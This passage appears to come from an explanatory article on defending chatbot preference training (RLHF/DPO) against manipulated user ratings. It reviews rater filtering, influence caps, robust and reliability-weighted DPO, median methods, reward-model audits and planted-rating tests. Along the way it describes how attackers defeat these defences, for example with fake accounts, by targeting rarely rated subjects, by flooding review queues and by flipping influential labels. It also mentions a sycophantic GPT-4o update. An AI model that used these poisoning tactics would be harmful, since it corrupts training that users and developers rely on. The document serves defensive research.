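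Fleisig and colleagues tested how well common filters separate bad raters from sincere ones. They needed data that still included the bad raters, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. One was DICES, including the 19 raters whom Aroyo's team had dropped. The other was a survey of 207 online workers; its organizers had excluded 40 for similar reasons. They tried three filters: MACE, a relative of the Dawid-Skene model; CrowdTruth, which allows for ambiguous items; and a simple measure of how often each rater agreed with the others.

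MACE and the simple agreement measure classified raters in DICES most accurately when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4%, which is two to five people. On the survey, no filter was more accurate than keeping everyone. Removing more raters eventually moved the average label away from that of the sincere raters, and usually reduced the variety of opinion in the data. The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters based on their labels.

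One reason for the poor results is that the filters are designed to catch random answers. Most of the bad raters were indistinguishable from sincere ones, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Repeating an answer can make a rater look reliable. If sincere raters call a third of replies unsafe, someone who marks everything safe will disagree with them 33% of the time. By the earlier estimate for DICES, two sincere raters disagree about 36% of the time. A filter based on agreement would therefore rank the person who marks everything safe slightly above the average sincere rater.

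These bad raters were mostly people doing careless work for money, and the organizers may have misidentified some of them. The study doesn't show how the filters would perform against a deliberate attack. An attacker who tries to look normal should be harder to find than a careless rater.

### Tests that might separate the two

The developer can learn more by asking both groups about replies on which their motives would lead to different ratings:

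| Test | Former patients | Supplement sellers | Careless raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reply twice | Same rating | Same rating | Often a different rating |
| A slower schedule for diazepam | Approve | Object | No pattern |
| A fast schedule for alprazolam, a similar drug | Object | May not bother to object | No pattern |
| "Throw the rest away tonight" | Object | Must lie openly or undermine their own aim | No pattern |
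| "Why is this harmful?" | Describe what went wrong | Give a false or vague reason | Give an empty answer |

Consistency across subjects helps distinguish dissent from manipulation, because a sincere concern usually applies to more than one case. But real expertise can be narrow, and someone who has only taken diazepam may have no opinion about alprazolam. A careful attacker could also object to replies about both drugs to appear consistent.

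Answers to clear cases are harder to fake when the cases are close to the disputed subject. The developer would learn nothing about the sellers from questions about nerve gas, because the sellers can answer those truthfully without working against their own aim. But if they truthfully rate "throw the rest away tonight", they train the chatbot against the advice they want it to give. The sellers could respond by lying only about subtle cases, which would at least limit how bad the resulting advice could be.

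Stated reasons are the easiest to fake, since a language model can write a moving account of withdrawal in seconds. Relying on them also disadvantages sincere people who can't explain their judgment well. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) mentions a method that uses raters' explanations to separate mistakes from valid disagreement, but it was designed for a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

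Still, examining raters' reasons may be the most useful of these tests, because the developer can check the claims they make. If a rater writes that the schedule is too fast for someone who has taken diazepam for ten years, a pharmacist can find out whether that is true. If it is, the developer should correct the specification, even if a supplement seller wrote the comment. This works for factual disputes, but nobody can check whether it is harmful to write a business plan for a tobacco company. In cases like that, the developer has to decide how much weight to give the minority's values.

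No published experiment seems to have given these tests to both sincere dissenters and people paid to imitate them. Until one has, failing a test is a reason to have a person review the account, but not enough reason to discard its ratings.

### The cost of excluding a group

When manipulators are rare, even a fairly good test for them can remove more dissenters than manipulators. If it removes most of a group, the standard of harm can shift too. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of raters, and 90% of them consider a reply unsafe, compared with 20% of everyone else. Removing the minority lowers the share of "unsafe" votes from 34% to 20%, which makes a penalty based on vote counts much smaller. The developer may even think the data has improved, because the chance that two random raters disagree about the reply falls from 45% to 32%.

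The people whose labels are removed are also the people the chatbot is most likely to harm in this way. Training on the remaining labels does less to discourage the reply they objected to, and their further complaints will look even more unusual.

Ivey and colleagues offer an alternative to exclusion. Their model, NUTMEG, extends MACE by giving each reply a separate true label for every group of raters. In the model, raters give their group's label when they are paying attention and otherwise follow some habit of their own. NUTMEG therefore treats a group's consistent disagreement with the majority as a real view, but treats a rater who disagrees with everyone, including their own group, as unreliable.

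The researchers simulated 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority, with five labels for each item. As the two groups disagreed about more items, the older methods got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG continued to recover most of them. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. With real raters, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better, but their predictions for offensiveness did not improve significantly.

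Small groups need many more ratings. In another simulation, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of the raters, but a group of 10% needed more than 15. With five randomly chosen raters per item, 59% of items would have no rater from the smaller group. The developer could assign more raters from that group to each item.

NUTMEG could also help an attacker, because it assumes that the groups are genuine. If users report their own group, manipulators can claim whichever one suits them, and they could easily outnumber the real members of a small group. The researchers suggest that a developer could instead group raters by their behaviour, though they haven't tested this. Manipulators who all told the same lie might then form their own group, and the model would record the lie as that group's sincere opinion.

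### The privacy cost

Ilagan acknowledges that users may object to others reading their conversations. With five raters per reply, five strangers might read what someone wrote about their addiction or their marriage. Removing names may not hide the person's identity if they have also mentioned their job, their town and an unusual illness. Cross-rating could also expose users to distressing conversations they didn't ask to see.

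The developer can ask for permission first, but people may be least willing to share the conversations in which harm matters most. A language model could change the personal details in a conversation, though it might remove one that determines whether the reply is dangerous, such as how long the user has been taking a drug. Paid raters who have signed confidentiality agreements are safer for sensitive subjects, but they cost more and may include few people from the minority whose judgment the developer needs.

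Methods for protecting minorities and finding coordinated accounts need additional personal data. NUTMEG requires the developer to assign every rater to a group, and finding coordinated accounts may require records of devices and internet addresses. Ivey and colleagues argue that the benefit of better representation outweighs the risk of collecting data about groups. That may be true for age or education, but it is less clear for people who could lose a job or face prosecution if others learned which group they belonged to. Those people also have good reason not to disclose their group when asked.

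## Limiting the damage when manipulation goes undetected

Some false ratings will get past any screening, because patient attackers and sincere users can be hard to tell apart. A developer can still limit how much the remaining ratings change the chatbot. Many of the defences below work without identifying anyone.

### Capping each account's influence

Suppose 99 users each mark a reply unsafe, and one account marks it safe 150 times. If the developer counts every vote, "safe" wins with 60%, even though users favor "unsafe" by 99 to 1. The simplest cap is to let each account vote only once on each reply, which takes very little to implement.

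It doesn't stop someone who rates 150 different replies about diazepam once each. To limit that person's influence, the developer can cap the total weight of an account's ratings on a subject, for example by dividing each rating's weight by the number of ratings the account has given on that subject. An account with 150 ratings then has the same total weight as an account with one.

This gives too little weight to honest people who rate a lot. A pharmacist who reports 40 dangerous replies would count as one person. As a compromise, each account could have a total weight equal to the square root of its number of ratings. The pharmacist would then have a weight of 6.3 and the attacker 12.2, still far below the combined weight of the 99 honest users. The cap should apply only to training, so that reviewers can still read all 40 of the pharmacist's reports.

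Fake accounts defeat all of these caps. If the attacker opens 120 accounts and votes once from each, "safe" wins again, by 120 to 99. Requiring a phone number, a payment or a few months of ordinary use makes each account harder to open, but the attacker needs only one more account than there are honest voters. If five honest users have rated a reply, six fake accounts are enough. Caps therefore protect popular subjects best, and an attacker can choose to target less popular ones.

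A cap on the combined weight of all user ratings doesn't have this weakness. The earlier example had 200 honest and 300 false preference pairs about diazepam. If the honest pairs came from trusted raters and the false ones from users, the dangerous advice would win 60% of the comparisons without a cap. If the developer limits user ratings on each subject to a quarter of the weight of the trusted labels, the 300 false pairs count as 50. The careful advice then wins 80%, and it would still win 80% if the attacker sent a million more false pairs. But the cap also prevents honest users from outvoting the trusted raters when the trusted raters are wrong.

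### Correcting for a known rate of false labels

The next defence is a training method that expects some labels to be wrong. The best-known example is robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues published in 2024. Ordinary DPO gives each pair a loss of $\ell(g) = -\log\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the chatbot's score for the reply labeled better minus its score for the other reply. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped, the corrected loss, as Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, give it, is equivalent to

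$$\ell_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(g) - \epsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

The second term subtracts some of the loss the pair would have had with the opposite label. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped and the chatbot favours the truly better reply by 1 point. With honest labels, the ordinary loss would be 0.31. The corrected loss is 0.19 when the label is right and 1.44 when it is wrong. Since 90% of labels are right, the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with honest labels.

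The correction depends on the errors being spread evenly. If a share $q$ of the labels on some question favours the worse reply, training with the corrected loss has the same effect as ordinary training with a share of

$$\frac{q - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

When honest raters all agree and random errors flip 10% of their labels, $q$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.1 and the result is 0, so the correction removes the errors. In the uncapped diazepam example, $q$ is 0.6, but the false pairs are only about 0.3% of the whole dataset. A developer who set $\epsilon$ to 0.003 would get 0.6006, almost the same as with no correction. A cautious developer who set it to 0.1 would get 0.625, and the dangerous advice would lead by 0.51 points instead of 0.41. The correction strengthens the majority label on each question, and a targeted attack can make the false label the majority.

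### Weighting each label separately

A single flip rate also can't show which labels are false. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) instead gives each comparison its own weight between 0 and 1. A comparison with a weight of 1 trains the chatbot as usual, one with a weight of 0.5 has no effect, and one with a weight of 0 trains it as if the label were reversed. The method first trains with ordinary DPO. It then lowers the weight of each comparison whose label strongly contradicts the resulting model, trains again and repeats. Comparisons whose labels match the model keep their full weight.

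In the researchers' tests on a language model with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, performance did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose. Performance was also better than with ordinary DPO on the original labels, possibly because those labels contained mistakes too.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method of this kind. Suppose a developer knows exactly how strongly honest raters favour one reply, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. If the gap between the replies is $d$ points, the best possible guess about a single label is wrong with probability

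$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

That is 27% for a gap of 1 point and 5% for a gap of 3. Finding every flipped label among 100,000 comparisons would require gaps of around 11.5 points, which few real comparisons have. With gaps that large, honest raters would be expected to give only about one surprising label in the whole dataset.

Their proof that the method finds the detectable flips holds even when an attacker chooses which labels to flip, but it covers only a simplified model and assumes that the first round of training points in roughly the right direction. On a subject where false labels outnumber honest ones, the first round may favour the dangerous advice, and the method would then lower the weights of the honest labels.

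### Removing the most influential comparisons

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how much flipping each comparison's label would change training. They then remove the $K$ comparisons with the largest effect, where $K$ is the highest number of flips the developer expects, without trying to identify which labels are false. The removed comparisons are between very different replies. An attacker can't prevent a comparison's removal by flipping its label, because flipping reverses the direction of the comparison's effect but not its size. A softer version gives these comparisons less weight instead of removing them.

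The researchers flipped 48,000 labels, 30% of a dataset of Reddit comments, and measured how far each trained model ended up from one trained on honest labels:

| Attack | No trimming | Remove comparisons | Reduce their weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the most influential labels | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Flip labels to reach a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The first row is the best case for removal, because the defence deletes exactly the comparisons the attacker flipped. In the second row, all three models were also trained with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and removal reduced the remaining distance by only 9%.

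For smaller attacks, removing honest data and adding the penalty could do more harm than good. The theory doesn't show when removal is worthwhile. The paper's guarantee adds the effect of deleting comparisons to the effect of the flipped labels that remain. The version of this total that a developer can calculate from the data is always at least as large as the greatest effect $K$ flips could have on ordinary DPO. The guarantee also covers only simplified models and flipped labels, while ordinary users mostly add new ratings.

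### Medians and strategyproof training

One rater can change an average a lot, but a median limits the effect of an extreme score. Suppose five raters score a reply's harm from 0 to 10. Four give it 7, 8, 8 and 9, and the fifth thinks it deserves a 6 but gives it a 0 to bring the result down. The lie lowers the average from 7.6 to 6.4, but the median is 8 either way. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by lying.

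A developer can apply the same idea to whole reward models by dividing users into nine groups, training one model on each group's ratings, and scoring every reply with the median of the nine models' scores. If each account always belongs to the same group, an attacker with four accounts can corrupt at most four models, fewer than half. An attacker with a hundred accounts would have some in nearly every group, and the median would offer much less protection. Each model also learns from only a ninth of the data, so the 200 honest comparisons about diazepam would become about 22 per model.

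In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that, with existing methods, a single dishonest rater can make the chatbot arbitrarily bad for the raters as a whole. They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method produces a chatbot $k$ times worse than the best possible one, where $k$ is the number of raters. With ten raters, that could mean getting only a tenth of the achievable benefit.

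Their own algorithm estimates what each rater wants, combines the estimates with a median, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. It is approximately strategyproof, meaning that raters can gain little by misreporting their preferences. If the data cover the relevant replies well enough, the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and labels grow. Ordinary users who each give two or three ratings would probably provide too little data for it to work well.

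A median can lead to bad outcomes because it ignores how strongly people feel. If 60 users slightly prefer a shorter answer and 40 badly need the seizure warning that it leaves out, the median favours the shorter answer. Strategyproofness also removes the incentive to lie about preferences, but it doesn't guarantee protection against harmful ones. A supplement seller who wants the chatbot to give bad advice can report that preference truthfully, and the method will count it like any other.

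### Using a second model's confidence

Another approach is to have a second model decide how much each comparison should count. Afzali's team trained a small model on part of a set of human preferences and had it label the remaining pairs. They then trained a larger chatbot on those labels, giving each pair a weight of

$$C = 2\,(\sigma(d) - 0.5)$$

where $d$ is the difference between the small model's scores for the two replies. A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, and a difference of 3 gives a weight of 0.91. The chatbot therefore learns mostly from pairs that the small model finds easy to separate.

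To test this against manipulation, the researchers poisoned the small model's own training data with pairs that marked a harmful reply as better. They then measured how often a separate reward model preferred the trained chatbot's replies to harmlessness prompts over those from before preference training:

| Poisoned share of the small model's data | Weighted by confidence | Method without weighting |
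|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| 10% | 67.1% | 66.0% |
| 15% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| 20% | 65.1% | 62.2% |

Confidence weighting slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and at 5% it was slightly worse. The two methods also trained the small model differently, so the weights may not explain the whole difference. Afzali and colleagues conclude that confidence weighting needs a small model that already reflects the intended preferences reasonably well. A poisoned model can assign high confidence to false labels, which gives them more weight.

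Training the second model only on trusted labels and using it to weight user ratings would probably be safer, though this experiment didn't test that. The second model would also need regular updates. When the researchers used theirs to judge new replies as the chatbot wrote them, the replies differed from those the model had learned to judge, and the chatbot scored 55.1% on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness test, compared with 85.3% for a chatbot trained with a dedicated reward model.

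### Giving trusted labels the final say

If user ratings only determine which replies reviewers read, a false rating can waste a reviewer's time but can't supply a false label. Attackers can still flood the review queue. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 complaints a day, and honest users send 600, half of them justified. The reviewers find 300 bad replies. If attackers send another 5,400 complaints about good replies and the reviewers read a random 1,000, they find only about 50. If the false complaints come from 60 accounts, a limit of one complaint per account per day reduces the queue to at most 660, which the reviewers can read in full.

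A developer who wants to train on user ratings directly can let a trusted safety score veto them. The veto works like the earlier safety floor, with user approval in place of the helpfulness score. This stops users from getting a dangerous reply rewarded, but not from getting a good one punished. Suppose manipulative users praise dangerous advice about diazepam and mark careful advice as bad:

| Reply | Trusted score | User approval | With a veto below 0.5 | With a limited adjustment |
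|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous schedule | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Careful advice with a seizure warning | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Vague suggestion to ask a pharmacist | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The veto blocks the dangerous schedule the attackers wanted, but the vague reply now ranks above the careful one, so they have still made the chatbot less useful to people coming off diazepam.

The last column avoids this by starting from the trusted score and letting user approval $u$ change it only slightly:

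$$r = t + 0.1\,(u - 0.5)$$

where $t$ is the trusted score. If $u$ is between 0 and 1, users can raise or lower a score by at most 0.05. They can therefore reverse the order of two replies only if the trusted scores are within 0.1 of each other, regardless of how many accounts they control. The adjustment is useful for tone and length, where users know best and mistakes are cheap.

This protection depends on the quality of the trusted score. A safety score may not change when a reply includes an invented animal or a false headline, so the developer also needs a trusted score for accuracy. If two replies are equally safe and accurate but one mentions a brand of vitamins, attackers can still use false ratings to make the chatbot advertise the brand. A user who finds an error that the trusted scorer can't detect will have almost no effect on training, so complaints should still go to a reviewer.

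### Auditing the reward model and its data

A developer who trains a separate reward model can check it before using it to train the chatbot. The simplest way is to keep a fixed set of trusted comparisons on each sensitive subject and score them with both the old and new reward models. If the new model favors careful advice about sedatives by a smaller margin than the old one did, while its other scores are stable, someone should read the recent ratings on that subject. DPO and KTO don't use a separate reward model, so the developer can run this check only after training has changed the chatbot.

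This audit covers only subjects that someone thought to include. Shi and colleagues looked inside the reward model instead. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into 16,384 patterns, then compared how active each one was in the replies raters had preferred and in those they had rejected:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

Here $h_i^+$ is the total activity of pattern $i$ in preferred replies, $h_i^-$ is its activity in rejected ones, and $C$ is a constant that keeps rarely active patterns from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the highest-scoring patterns for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the top rating. In a check of 500 patterns, GPT-4o gave the same rating as a person more than 80% of the time.

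The patterns need careful interpretation. GPT-4o described the top pattern as representing harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, yet the pattern was more active in the preferred replies, possibly because chatbots often name the harm they are refusing to help with. A reviewer who relied on the description alone might think the reward model had been corrupted.

The researchers next gave every pair a safety score, which is high when the preferred reply activates the patterns linked to safe behaviour more strongly than the rejected reply does. They had earlier used these scores to choose which labels an attacker should flip. To clean the data, they removed the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores and trained again. The smaller reward model's result on a safety test rose from 92.3 to 94.2, compared with 93.0 after removing 4% at random. The larger model's result rose from 94.9 to 96.5, but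 fell to 94.3 after random removal. Removing more pairs brought no further improvement.

These tests used the original dataset, so they show that the audit can find unhelpful pairs, but not that it can find planted ones. It may also find planted ones, because flipping a pair's label reverses the sign of its safety score. The pairs that do the most damage when flipped would move from the top of the list to the bottom, where the cleaning method looks for pairs to remove. But if the developer trains the audit's reward model on the poisoned data, the patterns taken from that model may no longer separate safe from unsafe behaviour. It would be better to take them from a reward model trained on trusted labels.

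The list is useful even if the automatic cleaning fails. In the earlier experiment, flipping 510 of the most important pairs did serious damage, and a few trusted raters could recheck that many within days. Rechecking the same number of random pairs would protect the model much less.

### Testing with planted ratings

The developer can find out how well all these defences work together by attacking a copy of the system. The test plants false ratings that would be harmless even if they worked, such as praise for soup recipes that include a bay leaf:

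1. Copy the training data, and set up simulated accounts with ordinary-looking records.
2. Have these accounts add false ratings, using a different number in each copy. Include a copy with none. The ratings should go through the same screening, caps and training as real ones.
3. Train a chatbot on each copy and ask it for soup recipes, using questions that don't resemble the planted ones.
4. Compare how often each chatbot recommends a bay leaf, and compare the results with a tolerance set in advance.

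Hillel and colleagues used a similar design to study false headlines. They planted between 10 and 1,000 ratings and did 60 training runs per headline for each combination, but they didn't include the defences a company might have. Repeated runs are important because training involves chance. A developer that can't afford many full runs could do most of them with a smaller chatbot and confirm the result on the large one.

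The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| False ratings | Soup recipes with a bay leaf | General test score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 71% |
| 30 | 6% | 71% |
| 100 | 8% | 70% |
| 300 | 19% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 71% |

This chatbot would fail a rule that 300 false ratings from 30 accounts may raise the rate of the planted behaviour by no more than three percentage points. One person could submit 300 ratings in about five hours, so a developer whose rule covered only 100 would be tolerating an attack that takes very little effort. Even if training runs did not vary, detecting a rise from 6% to 9% would take about 1,200 answers from each chatbot.

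The general test shows nothing wrong in any row, and real general tests are likely to miss the damage too. If five of a test's 1,000 questions are about the planted subject, getting all five wrong lowers the score by half a percentage point, which is well within the test's margin of error of about three points. General tests are more useful against clumsy attacks. When Shi's team flipped the 5% of labels for which a reward model scored the replies furthest apart, their smaller model's score for ordinary conversation fell from 89 to 58. When they instead chose labels for their effect on safety, the conversation score rose slightly, to 91, even though safety got worse.

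The developer should test more than one planted habit, because some things are easier to plant than others. It should also try an invented fact, a pattern of false complaints about correct answers, and a behaviour that appears only with a particular cue. The test should also vary the number of accounts, since caps may stop 300 ratings from one account but not 300 ratings spread across 300 accounts. Repeating the test with the defences turned off one at a time shows which of them matter. The developer must never release a chatbot trained on one of these copies, because the copies contain deliberately planted manipulation.

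A failed test shows that a given number of false ratings is enough, but passing doesn't prove that number safe, because a cleverer attacker may need fewer. The lower bound in the earlier paper by Yang and colleagues gives a number of flips below which an attack can't succeed, but only for simplified DPO. The bound is also lower if the attacker will accept a near miss. In the earlier example, fully reaching the target took at least 200 flips, but reducing the remaining push to 10 takes at least 150. For a real chatbot, the developer has only the planted test and should leave a wide margin.

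### Records and rollback

If a developer discovers an attack after release, the chatbot has already learned from the false ratings, so deleting them isn't enough. The quickest remedy is to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The developer then removes the false ratings and trains again.

To do this, the developer must know which version predates the manipulation. For each rating, it should record the account, the date, the chatbot version that wrote the reply, the weight the rating had and the training batch it went into. It should also save every released chatbot, every reward model and the exact data used to train each one. If the false ratings began in March and the developer notices them in June, the February version may be the last one trained without them, even if nobody saw a problem until May.

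Behaviour that a chatbot learned from false ratings can also pass to the next chatbot, through a reward model trained on those ratings, example replies that the first chatbot wrote, or labels that it supplied as an AI grader. The developer therefore needs a record of which models and datasets came from which others, and may have to replace several of them. Once the developer knows what the attackers were trying to change, it should test every replacement on that subject.

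Keeping such detailed records conflicts with users' interest in having their conversations deleted. The developer could delete the text and keep only a coded account number, the batch and the weight. It could then still find every model that learned from a suspicious account, but it couldn't judge whether the account's ratings were false. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text until the developer has trained and tested the next version or two, and to keep the rest of the record longer.

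The developer can use the planted ratings to rehearse the clean-up. The developer picks a test copy that learned the bay leaf habit, uses the records to remove the simulated accounts' ratings and everything derived from them, and trains again. If the new chatbot still adds bay leaves more often than the one trained without false ratings, the records are incomplete.
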